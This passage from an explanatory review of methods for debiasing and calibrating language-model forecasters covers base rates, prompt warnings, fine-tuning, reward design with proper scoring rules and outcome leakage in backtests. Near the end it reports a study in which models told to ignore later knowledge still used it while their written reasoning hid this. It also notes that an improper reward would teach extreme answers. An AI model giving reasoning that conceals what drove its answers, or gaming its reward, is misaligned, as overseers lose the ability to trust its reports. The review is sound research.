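| Question | Base rate | Gain over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Will a swimming world record stand? | 99% | 0.240 |
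| Will a count of armed-conflict events rise? | 23% | 0.073 |
| Will a share price rise? | 58% | 0.006 |
| Will a US economic series rise? | 42% | 0.006 |

A base rate is most useful to a forecaster when it is close to 0% or 100%. Knowing that swimming records almost always stand is nearly enough to forecast whether one will be broken, but knowing that 58% of share prices rose is little help in forecasting whether the next one will rise.

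Murphy used these rates to build a forecaster with no language model, which answers each data-series question with the base rate for its type. It scored 0.174, compared with 0.139 for Murphy's full system. Of three other AI systems, only Grok 4.20 did significantly better than the base-rate forecaster on these questions. The comparison may slightly favor the base-rate forecaster, because one description of the rates suggests that they come from all ForecastBench questions, including later ones.

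Adding the rates to the prompt barely affected Murphy's full system, which could search for better data. A supplied base rate is therefore more likely to help a model that can't search, especially on questions where the rate is extreme.

### Having the model look the rate up

Several recent systems tell a model to establish a base rate and give it the tools to find one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a test environment in which models forecast past Polymarket events using only news from before each forecast date. Their prompt tells the model to "set the outside view first", and then to move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. It also gives a formula for turning a historical count into a probability. If an event has happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance of at least one more is

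1 − e^(−kt/n).

If an event occurs at a constant rate and has happened three times in 20 years, it has a 7% chance of happening in the next six months. This estimate would be misleading if all three events had happened in the past year.

The study can't show whether this advice helped, because the models got the same instruction with and without the research tools. The news articles and other tools together improved the Brier score of all 12 models. GPT-5.5, for example, improved from 0.698 to 0.564 on a version of the score that sums the squared errors across all possible outcomes. Without the tools, four of the models scored worse than a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability, even though they were told to start from the outside view. They might have done even worse without that instruction.

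*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment and outside-view instruction to train a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. Its main comparisons vary the number of forecast dates used in training, the model's memory and the scaling of the model's rewards. They don't isolate the effect of the outside-view instruction either, so neither system's good results are evidence that the instruction helps.

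*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* comes closest to a separate measurement. Its system first chooses a statistical model for the question, searches for the numbers that model needs, and calculates a base probability. It then looks for factors the calculation leaves out and multiplies the odds to account for each one. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980 with GPT-5.4, and adding the other factors improved this to 0.0938. Two statistical forecasting models given a year of past values scored about 0.124.

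Most of the accuracy on these questions therefore came from the base calculation. But none of the paper's tests removes that step, so they can't show how well GPT-5.4 would have done with the same data but without an explicit starting point. For the questions about stock price ranges, the base probability also usually came from a price model rather than from how often similar events had happened. The system typically took the current price and calculated how likely a random movement was to reach the threshold.

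The reference-class problem remains even here, because the system has to decide which past movements are relevant. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the question is whether it will be above $105 in ten trading days. The chance is about 22% if daily changes have a standard deviation of 2%, as in a calm recent month, and about 30% if the standard deviation is 3%, as over a more turbulent year. GPT-5.4 used the same kind of price model for 92% of the stock questions, but estimated the size of future movements from past prices, option prices or both. All three approaches scored better than the prediction market's prices, so the choice wasn't critical on these questions.

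The adjustment for the individual case may be the weaker step. When another language model reviewed GPT-5.4's adjustments, it rated 73% as in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. It rated adjustments as too large much more often than too small, but it had access to the outcomes, which may have made some reasonable adjustments look excessive.

Murphy's experiment with Bayes' rule also suggests that models adjust too far. It started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none, and had a model rate how well each search result fitted each possible outcome. The best-scoring variant gave those ratings only 35% of their full weight on the log-odds scale. The individual ratings may have been too strong, or several results may have repeated the same evidence. The 35% weight is also tentative, because Murphy chose it on the same 80 questions used to score it. But if models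 tend to adjust too far, a developer could keep the base rate and shrink the adjustment, as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does. For example, if the base rate is 20% and a model raises its forecast to 50% because of the details of the case, halving the adjustment on the log-odds scale gives 33%.

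## Warning a model about bias and training it on outcomes

Bias training is meant to improve the forecaster so that the forecasts don't need correcting afterwards. With a language model, a developer can try this by adding a warning or a role to the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. The developer can instead train the model further on examples of good forecasts or on the outcomes of past questions.

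### Bias training for people

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four components for debiasing training: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback on their own errors, and coach them through extended practice. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two combinations of these components in two experiments with about 240 people each. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that explained three biases and suggested remedies. Others spent about an hour playing a detective game that gave them feedback on how biased their own decisions had been and new problems to practice on.

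The game lowered participants' scores on tests of bias by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. Two or three months later, the reductions were still 35% and 24%. The video lowered the scores by 19% and 26% at first, and by about 20% at the later test in both experiments.

Being better at recognizing biases did not mean being better at avoiding them. Right after the first experiment's training, the video group scored higher than the game group at identifying the three biases (69 out of 100 against 59), but the game group's own judgments had improved more. Feedback and practice may explain the difference, though the game also took twice as long. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before.

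Sellier et al. (2019) compared trained with untrained business students by giving them the first game either before or after an unannounced exercise, a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that the trained students were 29% less likely to make the reckless choice, while a review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, puts the figure at 19%. The review also cautions that the students may have learned one specific trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

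These studies measured biased judgments, not forecast accuracy. The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to a 45-minute course on probability or to no training, among other conditions. The course taught people to consider reference classes, to average the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. The project also taught a course called CHAMPS KNOW, which combined training against biases with political knowledge. The table groups Brier scores by when people made their forecasts. The scores are half the published values, which use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

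| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, alone, trained | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Year 2, in teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |

For people working alone, the course improved scores by 6% to 10%, which is a large improvement for 45 minutes of training. The results for teams in the second year were mixed, perhaps because teammates already corrected some of the same errors. The second-year results may also understate the effect, because some of the "untrained" forecasters had taken a different course the year before, on imagining scenarios. Training improved calibration and discrimination, but even trained forecasters remained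 somewhat overconfident.

The course was largely about biases, but when Satopää and colleagues applied their model of bias, information and noise to the tournament, much of the course's benefit seemed to come from less noise. This is probably because a shared method makes people's answers more alike. Suppose the right starting estimate for the chance of a coup is 30%, and two forecasters would start from hunches of 10% and 50%. Their hunches have no bias on average, but each is 20 points off. If both look up the same reference class and start from 30%, those errors disappear.

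A language model may gain less this way. Its runs often already agree to within a few percentage points, so a shared method can't bring them much closer. The model may still rely on irrelevant evidence in every run. A reminder to use a good method could reduce that noise, but only if the model can tell which evidence is irrelevant.

### Warning a model about optimism

A prompt can easily provide two of Fischhoff's four ingredients, the warning and the direction of the bias. Cho and Koshiyama tried both on GPT-5.4 in their test of invented scenarios. They told the model that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate the probability of bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% after rounding. Cho and Koshiyama compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed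 about a third of the bias.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Skew adds the errors on two questions, one about success and one about failure. If 3.6 points is the average fall across both questions, Skew fell by 7.2 points, which is most of its original value. If 3.6 points is the fall in the success estimates alone, the change in Skew also depends on the failure estimates, and the paper doesn't report how those changed. If GPT-5.4 had followed the warning literally, lowering its success estimates by 3.6 points and raising its failure estimates by the same amount, its Skew wouldn't have changed.

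The warning also described an error that GPT-5.4 didn't clearly make. In the main test, its probabilities for success and failure added up to more than 100%, but they didn't favor success. It would have been more accurate to warn the model that its answers to both questions were too high.

### Why a true warning can fail

Even a true warning helps only if the model corrects by about the right amount. Suppose a model's forecasts are too high by β, and a warning leads it to subtract c from each one. The avoidable part of its Brier score changes from β² to (β − c)², which is an improvement only if c is between 0 and 2β. If the forecasts are 4 percentage points too high and the model subtracts 10, they end up 6 points too low, and the avoidable part of the score rises from 0.0016 to 0.0036.

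A warning about AI systems in general may also push a particular model's answers in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already leans toward no, so a warning that lowered all its answers would probably make them worse.

The model can't learn the size or sign of its own error from its training text, which mostly describes other forecasters, including people and older models. Morewedge and colleagues point out that people have the same difficulty. When people don't know how, or how much, they are biased, a stronger incentive to be accurate can make the bias worse. A developer with resolved questions can measure the model's error and state it in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that its forecasts for events of this kind have averaged 8 points too high. Once the error has been measured, however, an intercept corrects it more reliably than a prompt does.

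A single instruction also applies to forecasts that need different corrections. A warning about overconfidence is meant to lower a model's 95% forecasts, but the same model may give 65% to events that should get 80%. In the prompt study by Schoenegger and colleagues, such a warning changed almost nothing.

### Roles and summaries of human biases

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested broader instructions on 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Ten concerned beliefs, such as base-rate neglect and overconfidence. The other six concerned preferences, for instance in the following pair of choices:

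- You receive $1,000, then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000.
- You receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

The gain and loss versions both offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the gain version and gamble in the loss version, which is inconsistent.

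Assigning the models a role had a small effect on their answers. Telling them to think of themselves as a rational investor increased the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and by 3.3 points on the belief questions, though the increase on the belief questions was significant only at the 10% level. Telling them to act as an ordinary retail investor reduced the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions and had no significant effect on the belief questions.

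More detailed prompts worked no better. On three of the preference questions, Bini and colleagues supplemented the rational-investor role with a four-step procedure for calculating each option's value, which didn't reduce the bias. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choices, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the role alone, the summary reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%.

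Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The models may instead have imitated the choices that the summary describes in detail, despite the instruction at the end. Testing this would require giving the models an equally long text on an unrelated subject. The result is also weak evidence that a list of human biases would harm a probability forecast, because it concerns preferences between gambles, where there is no event to forecast.

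### Extrapolation bias in a series of numbers

Extrapolation bias is the tendency to expect recent movements to continue. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, compared prompts with further training as remedies for it. Their test uses artificial series of numbers, for which they could calculate the best possible forecast. Each number is a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random shock:

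xₜ = ρ · xₜ₋₁ + shock

The fraction ρ, called the persistence, ranges from 0 to 1, and the shocks average zero with a standard deviation of 20. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next number and 18 for the one after that. A forecaster who extrapolates too much might say 45 instead of 30. The best forecast is always 0 when ρ is 0, because the numbers are unrelated, and always the latest number when ρ is 1.

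Gao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B the last 40 numbers of a series and asked for the next two. They then revealed one more number and asked for the next two again, so the model forecast most numbers twice, first from two steps away and then from one. If the model overreacts to the new number, the actual numbers tend to fall short of the forecasts it has raised. A coefficient measures this tendency. At −0.36, when the model raises a forecast from 10 to 40, the actual number falls about 11 short of the new forecast, on average. The ideal coefficient is 0, which means that revisions don't predict errors.

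| Version | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −0.456 | −0.362 | −0.260 |
| "Rational investor" role | −0.472 | −0.382 | −0.255 |
| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.224 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.073 | −0.045 | −0.027 |

The role made almost no difference. The warning, which explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it, reduced the coefficient by about 40% when the persistence was 0.6 or 1. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, brought the coefficient close to zero.

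Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a series with its best possible forecast. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the model's size. The training cost a few hundred dollars but required access to the model's parameters, so they chose an open model. They tested the fine-tuned model on series it hadn't seen.

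The coefficient is a poor guide when ρ is 0. The right forecast is then always 0, so any movement in the forecasts is an error. If a model's two forecasts of each number are unrelated and vary by similar amounts, the coefficient will be near −0.5, whether the model follows the latest number or answers at random. Halving every forecast wouldn't change the coefficient. The coefficient of −0.438 therefore doesn't show that the warning failed on these series.

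The spread of the forecasts is better evidence, and it also favors fine-tuning. With ρ at 0, the original model's forecasts for the next number had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the numbers themselves. Fine-tuning reduced it to 4.0, which cut the avoidable squared error from about 357 to 16. Forecasts two steps ahead improved less. They should all have been 0, but after fine-tuning they still averaged 6, with a standard deviation of 12.

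Other models may need this correction less. When Bini and colleagues showed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro similar series as graphs, the models' forecasts for the next number were close to the best possible. The models overreacted when forecasting five steps ahead, as people do. Telling them what type of formula generated the series made even their forecasts for the next number more biased.

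### The same remedy on share prices

For real events, nobody knows the best possible forecast, so a developer has to train on what happened. Gao and colleagues did this with the monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500. They gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for a stock, without its name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. The training data ran from 2001 to 2011 and the test data from 2016 to 2024.

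For each extra percentage point that a share had gained in the latest month, the original model raised its forecast by 0.39 points, but the share's subsequent return was actually about 0.05 points lower. The rational-investor role increased the model's adjustment to 0.43 points, and the warning reduced it to 0.23. After fine-tuning, the adjustment was −0.12 points, so the model forecast a reversal, but more than twice as large as the actual reversal.

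Fine-tuning brought the model's reaction to recent returns much closer to reality, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it corrected the bias. But it also made the forecasts too high on average. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the average return in the test period, while the fine-tuned model's averaged 2.9%, or about 41% a year. By a rough calculation, always forecasting 1.1% would have been more accurate than either model. A developer who measures only the bias that the training targeted could miss a new one like this.

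The prompts were also somewhat more effective than Gao and colleagues suggest. The warning removed about 40% of the model's reaction to the latest return without changing any parameters, although Gao and colleagues argue that a prompt can't reach the bias because it lies in those parameters. Unlike the training data, however, the warning couldn't provide the size of the right correction.

### How a score becomes a reward

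A forecasting question has an outcome but no correct probability for a model to imitate, so training on outcomes usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's own answers and makes the better ones more likely. Turtel and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times, writing out its reasoning before each forecast. The software scored all eight forecasts against the outcome and subtracted their average score from each one. It then adjusted the model to make text that led to an above-average score more likely and text that led to a below-average score less likely.

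Suppose four forecasts for a question are 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. The table shows each forecast's reward relative to the average reward of the four.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average if 30% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.245 | +0.155 | +0.035 |
| 30% | −0.095 | +0.105 | +0.045 |
| 40% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
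| 70% | +0.305 | −0.295 | −0.115 |

If the event happens, training makes the 70% forecast more likely, even though it was the worst of the four. But over many similar questions, the 30% forecast receives the highest average reward.

This works because the Brier score is strictly proper. If the reward were instead the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the average reward for a forecast of p on events that happen 30% of the time would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest when p is 0. The model would learn to answer 0% for every unlikely event and 100% for every likely one.

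Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scores as training rewards. The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses the most. If an event happens, forecasting 2% instead of 10% adds 1.61 to the penalty under the logarithmic score but only 0.15 under the Brier score. The spherical score behaves much like the Brier score. The other two are beta scores. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. All five in theory reward the same honest forecast, but a model trains on a limited number of questions, and each score strengthens some answers more than others during training.

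### What outcome training changed

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and each included summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions for each reward and tested every copy on another 965. The last three columns of the table divide each copy's improvement into bias, noise and information, as percentages of the original model's Brier score.

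| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
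| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

All five copies improved. The Brier reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). The logarithmic reward lowered the calibration error by more than half.

Fitting a correction curve to the original model's forecasts might have achieved much of this improvement without training. With a calibration error of 0.110, closing the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in every bin lowers the Brier score by at least 0.110², or 0.012, which is more than half of the 0.021 gained from training. A curve would do somewhat less well on new questions than on those used to fit it, but it takes far less computation than training. The study doesn't compare the trained copies with a recalibrated version of the original model, so its results don't show how much training adds beyond recalibration.

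Training raised the AUC, which a single curve couldn't do, but the rise is probably smaller than the table suggests. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rewards, the AUC averaged 0.740 for both, compared with 0.725 for the original model. The average Brier score was 0.1651 with the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, so the Brier reward's narrow lead in the table was probably luck.

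#### How the model separates bias, noise and information

The division into bias, noise and information relies on the statistical model by Satopää and colleagues. It represents a forecast as

p = Φ(z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Here z is the forecaster's total of signals about the event, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the relevant information that the forecaster has. In the test set 28.5% of the events happened, which corresponds to an average total of −0.57. A forecaster with no information and no errors always has z = −0.57 and says 28%. A bias of +0.3 raises every such forecast to 39%.

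Suppose a forecaster has 30% of the information. A favorable signal of +0.5 raises the forecast to 47%, and an unfavorable one of −0.5 lowers it to 10%. Noise also raises and lowers forecasts, but it does so as often for events that happen as for events that don't, so the software can separate noise from information by comparing the forecasts for these two groups. Its estimates depend on the assumption that the signals follow a normal curve. For the logarithmic and Brier rewards, the three parts add up to an improvement of about 10%, while the actual improvement was about 11%.

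Reduced bias accounts for about 60% of the estimated gain with both of these rewards, whereas noise played a larger part in the Good Judgment course. One reason may be that GPT-OSS-120B started with an obvious bias that training could reduce. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained copies gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. The people in the tournament probably didn't share such a simple error.

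The rewards differed more in their effects on noise and information. Noise reduction accounts for about a quarter of the estimated gain with the logarithmic reward but only 4% with the Brier reward, where increased information accounts for more than a third. This contrast persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training, although both rewards then produced the same AUC. The AUCs can match despite the contrast because extra information raises AUC and extra noise lowers it.

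The reward may have added information only indirectly, by leading the model to write more. The copy trained with the Brier reward wrote more than twice as much text per answer as the one trained with the logarithmic reward, and the Beta(8,8) copy wrote about six times as much. These two copies also had the largest gains from information. Longer reasoning may have helped them use the articles better, in which case letting another copy write more could have a similar effect.

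#### Training and averaging

Repeated runs measure the noise more directly. Taking the median of five runs improved the original model's score by 0.0073, the Brier-trained copy's by 0.0038 and the log-trained copy's by 0.0026, so training had already removed some of the scatter that averaging reduces. A single run of either trained copy scored about 0.165, much better than the 0.179 from the original model's median of five. Combining the two corrections improved the score further, to 0.161 for the median of five Brier-trained runs.

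### Practice and feedback for people and models

Training on outcomes gives a model practice and feedback, which a warning does not, and gives it more of both than any person could get. People in the Good Judgment tournament answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. But questions stayed open for more than three months on average, so forecasters might have forgotten their reasoning by the time the outcome was known. GPT-OSS-120B practiced on thousands of questions, with eight attempts at each, and the outcomes were available immediately because the events had already happened.

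A person can learn more from a single question by working out whether a bad score came from bad reasoning or bad luck. Mellers and colleagues describe a question from September 2011 about whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their forecasts as months passed without a fatal clash. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

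A sensible forecaster wouldn't abandon base rates because of that result, but reinforcement learning would make the reasoning behind the low forecasts slightly less likely. Reversing the effect would take many other questions. The reward also applies to the whole answer, so a lucky guess strengthens any faulty reasoning that came before it. This is why outcome training needs thousands of questions, while fitting a slope and an intercept takes only a few hundred.

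A developer needs to refit the recalibration curve after training a model on outcomes, as with any new version of a model. If the old curve lowered forecasts by 10 points to correct a bias and training has removed that bias, the old curve will make the new forecasts 10 points too low.

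## How to test whether a correction carries over

Moving a correction from people to a language model is a bigger change than moving it to a new version of the same model. A sound test of whether it still works has four steps:

1. Fix the correction before looking at any test outcomes, including its slope or the rule for fitting one.
2. Collect human and model forecasts on the same questions and the same dates.
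3. Score both sets, with and without the correction, on questions that resolve after all those used for fitting.
4. Compare the model's gain with the human gain.

A correction method can work on a model even if the values fitted to people's forecasts don't. Suppose people's forecasts need a slope of 1.5 and a model's need 0.7. The human slope makes the model's forecasts worse, but a slope fitted to the model's own record improves them. A test should include both slopes. If it includes only the human one, a failure could mean either that the model's forecasts don't need the correction or that they need a different slope.

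The last step needs a confidence interval for the difference between the correction's gain for people and its gain for the model. A significant gain for people and a non-significant one for the model don't show that the correction failed to carry over, because the two gains may be nearly equal.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show how to test a correction without using outcomes from after the forecast date. They combined forecasts from four open models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. For each of 4,974 questions, they fitted the weights and the recalibration curve only to questions whose outcomes were already known on the forecast date. They also recalibrated the existing forecast by itself, to separate the gain from recalibration from the gain from adding the models. Adding the models lowered the Brier score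 from 0.0757 to 0.0732. After an eight-week gap, they tested the method again on 1,173 later questions that they had not used to design it.

The model should also forecast without seeing the human forecasts. If it copies the crowd, a correction that works on the crowd will seem to carry over, but only because it has been applied to the same forecasts twice. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast, the most it could add to that forecast fell by half. Hiding the crowd's forecast may not be enough, because models can find human forecasts in their training text or through a search, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns.

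### How leaked outcomes distort a correction

People made their forecasts before the outcomes existed. A model tested on the same questions later may have read about the outcomes in training, and this can bias the fitted slope. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome

Here w is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that leaked information moves a forecast. Suppose that without leaked information a model's forecasts are 30% and 70%, equally common and perfectly calibrated, and that w is 0.2. The 70% forecasts become 76% when the event happens and 56% when it doesn't. The 30% forecasts become 44% and 24%. These forecasts are less extreme than the leaked information justifies, so the best-fitting slope is about 2.4. On new questions, where nothing has leaked, the right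 slope is 1. A slope of 2.4 would raise the model's 70% forecasts to 88% and add 0.034 to their Brier score.

Extremizing can therefore seem to carry over from people to a model on old questions, even when the model doesn't need it. This distortion disappears if the model remembers every outcome perfectly, because forecasts of 0% and 100% that are always right need no correction. Overconfidence can also hide the distortion. A model that needs a slope of 0.5 when it doesn't know the outcomes might seem to need a slope of 1, meaning no correction, once some outcomes have leaked. A developer would then leave its overconfident forecasts uncorrected.

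A little leakage is enough to affect scores. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff doesn't settle whether outcomes leaked into its training data. Steady scores don't rule out leakage, and scores can drop for other reasons. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because their background knowledge was more up to date for those.

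Testing directly for memory is more informative. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked models whether cancer drug trials would run to completion. Claude Opus 5.5 saw only each trial's design, without its name or registry number, yet gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials. Its AUC was 0.899 on these trials but 0.722 on others whose final status first appeared in December 2025 or later. Some of that drop may be because the later trials were harder to predict.

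The inputs can leak outcomes too. In Fezzi's data, the registry had replaced each trial's planned number of patients with the actual number, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients alone separated completed trials from stopped ones with an AUC of 0.755. News searches can also leak outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics because the search engine had been shaped by later events.

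The choice of questions can distort the intercept as well. One data set of questions resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could resolve by then only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the set had resolved early in this way. An intercept fitted to many such questions would push new forecasts too high. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

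### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A developer might try to reuse old questions by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, with an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff.

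Without the instruction, the models did far better on the old questions, averaging a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.24 on the new ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243), so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the leak. Under the instruction, about 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from them. Less of the gap closed for politics (33%) than for business (91%), probably because models have read more about elections and wars.

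If a model is told to ignore an outcome it remembers and only partly obeys, the result may be worse for fitting a correction than if it had been given no instruction. Its forecast may drop from 99% to 80%, which looks like excessive caution. In Zhang and Stadie's blend, full recall doesn't change the slope, but partial recall makes it too steep. The instruction's effect on the slope is an inference, since the study didn't fit any slopes. The safest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist.

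### How many questions a test needs

Suppose events that a model gives 70% happen 80% of the time. Extremizing by √3, which helped one system but hurt GPT-5.1 in the test by Yuan and colleagues, raises 70% to 81%. The Brier score then improves by 0.055 when the event happens and worsens by 0.170 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0098, but the gain on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.09, about nine times as large. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions needed is

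n = (2.8 · standard deviation / gain)²,

or about 660.

That example is favorable because the correction produces almost exactly the right probability. If the events happen 78% of the time, the gain falls to 0.0053 and the test needs about 2,400 questions. Comparing the model with people also takes more questions. If the correction helps the model half as much as it helps people, the difference to detect is 0.0049. If the standard deviation is the same as in the first example, the test needs four times as many questions, or about 2,600.

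Related questions count for fewer, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If questions come in groups of m and the gains within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 660 questions are worth only 178. The groups aren't always obvious. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a test in which a system forecasts the politics and economy of 2025 from September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a system that bets everything on one candidate can look brilliant or hopeless. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

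Even large tests can be inconclusive. Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on 1,173 later questions from 947 separate events or data series. It improved the Brier score by 0.0023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Judging by that interval's width, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 0.0038 or more, and detecting a gain of 0.0023 would have taken about 3,300 similar questions. Some subjects will never have that many. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, concludes that comparing forecasts with and without a suspect model takes more data than a macroeconomic series provides.

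### New subjects and new sources

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether a recalibration curve carries over to a new subject. It studies models acting as judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab used eight small judges and eight subjects, including mathematics, reading comprehension and computer code. They fitted a curve for each judge on each subject and applied it to the other seven, which made 448 transfers. For comparison, they also fitted curves to 16 answers from the new subject.

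| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | Another subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Slope and intercept | Another subject | −0.052 | 34% |
| Slope only | 16 answers from the new subject | −0.171 | 9% |
| Slope and intercept | 16 answers from the new subject | −0.136 | 12% |

The slope carried over fairly well by itself, but adding an intercept more than doubled the share of harmful transfers. A likely reason is that the intercept absorbs how often answers were right in the first subject, which can be very different in the second. Too little data isn't the main reason, since an intercept fitted to just 16 answers from the new subject did little harm.

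The large average gains are weak evidence about good forecasters, because these judges had an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction, far worse than always forecasting 50%. Four better judges started at 0.299, and applying a slope and intercept from another subject worsened their scores by 0.018 on average.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. The researchers had models estimate whether biological hypotheses were true, given the results of related experiments. They trained a model on two kinds of data, such as drug effects on cancer cells and gene-editing screens, and tested it on a third. Measured by Brier score, it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a model trained on all three, depending on which kind they held out. Calibration carried over, but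 discrimination, the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones, did not, because the model didn't know enough about the new subject.

Igoe and colleagues balanced every data set so that half the hypotheses were true, which meant that changes in the base rate could not affect the intercept. This made calibration easier than it would be in most forecasting. Base rates are rarely held constant across forecasting questions, which is one reason to give each source its own offset.

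An average over many sources can also hide where a correction works. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the gain from adding language models was 0.0004 on Polymarket and 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform. Half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions counted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* came from a single database of armed conflicts. Unless a test weights its sources or reports them separately, a correction that works for conflict counts could appear to work in general.

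### New versions of the model

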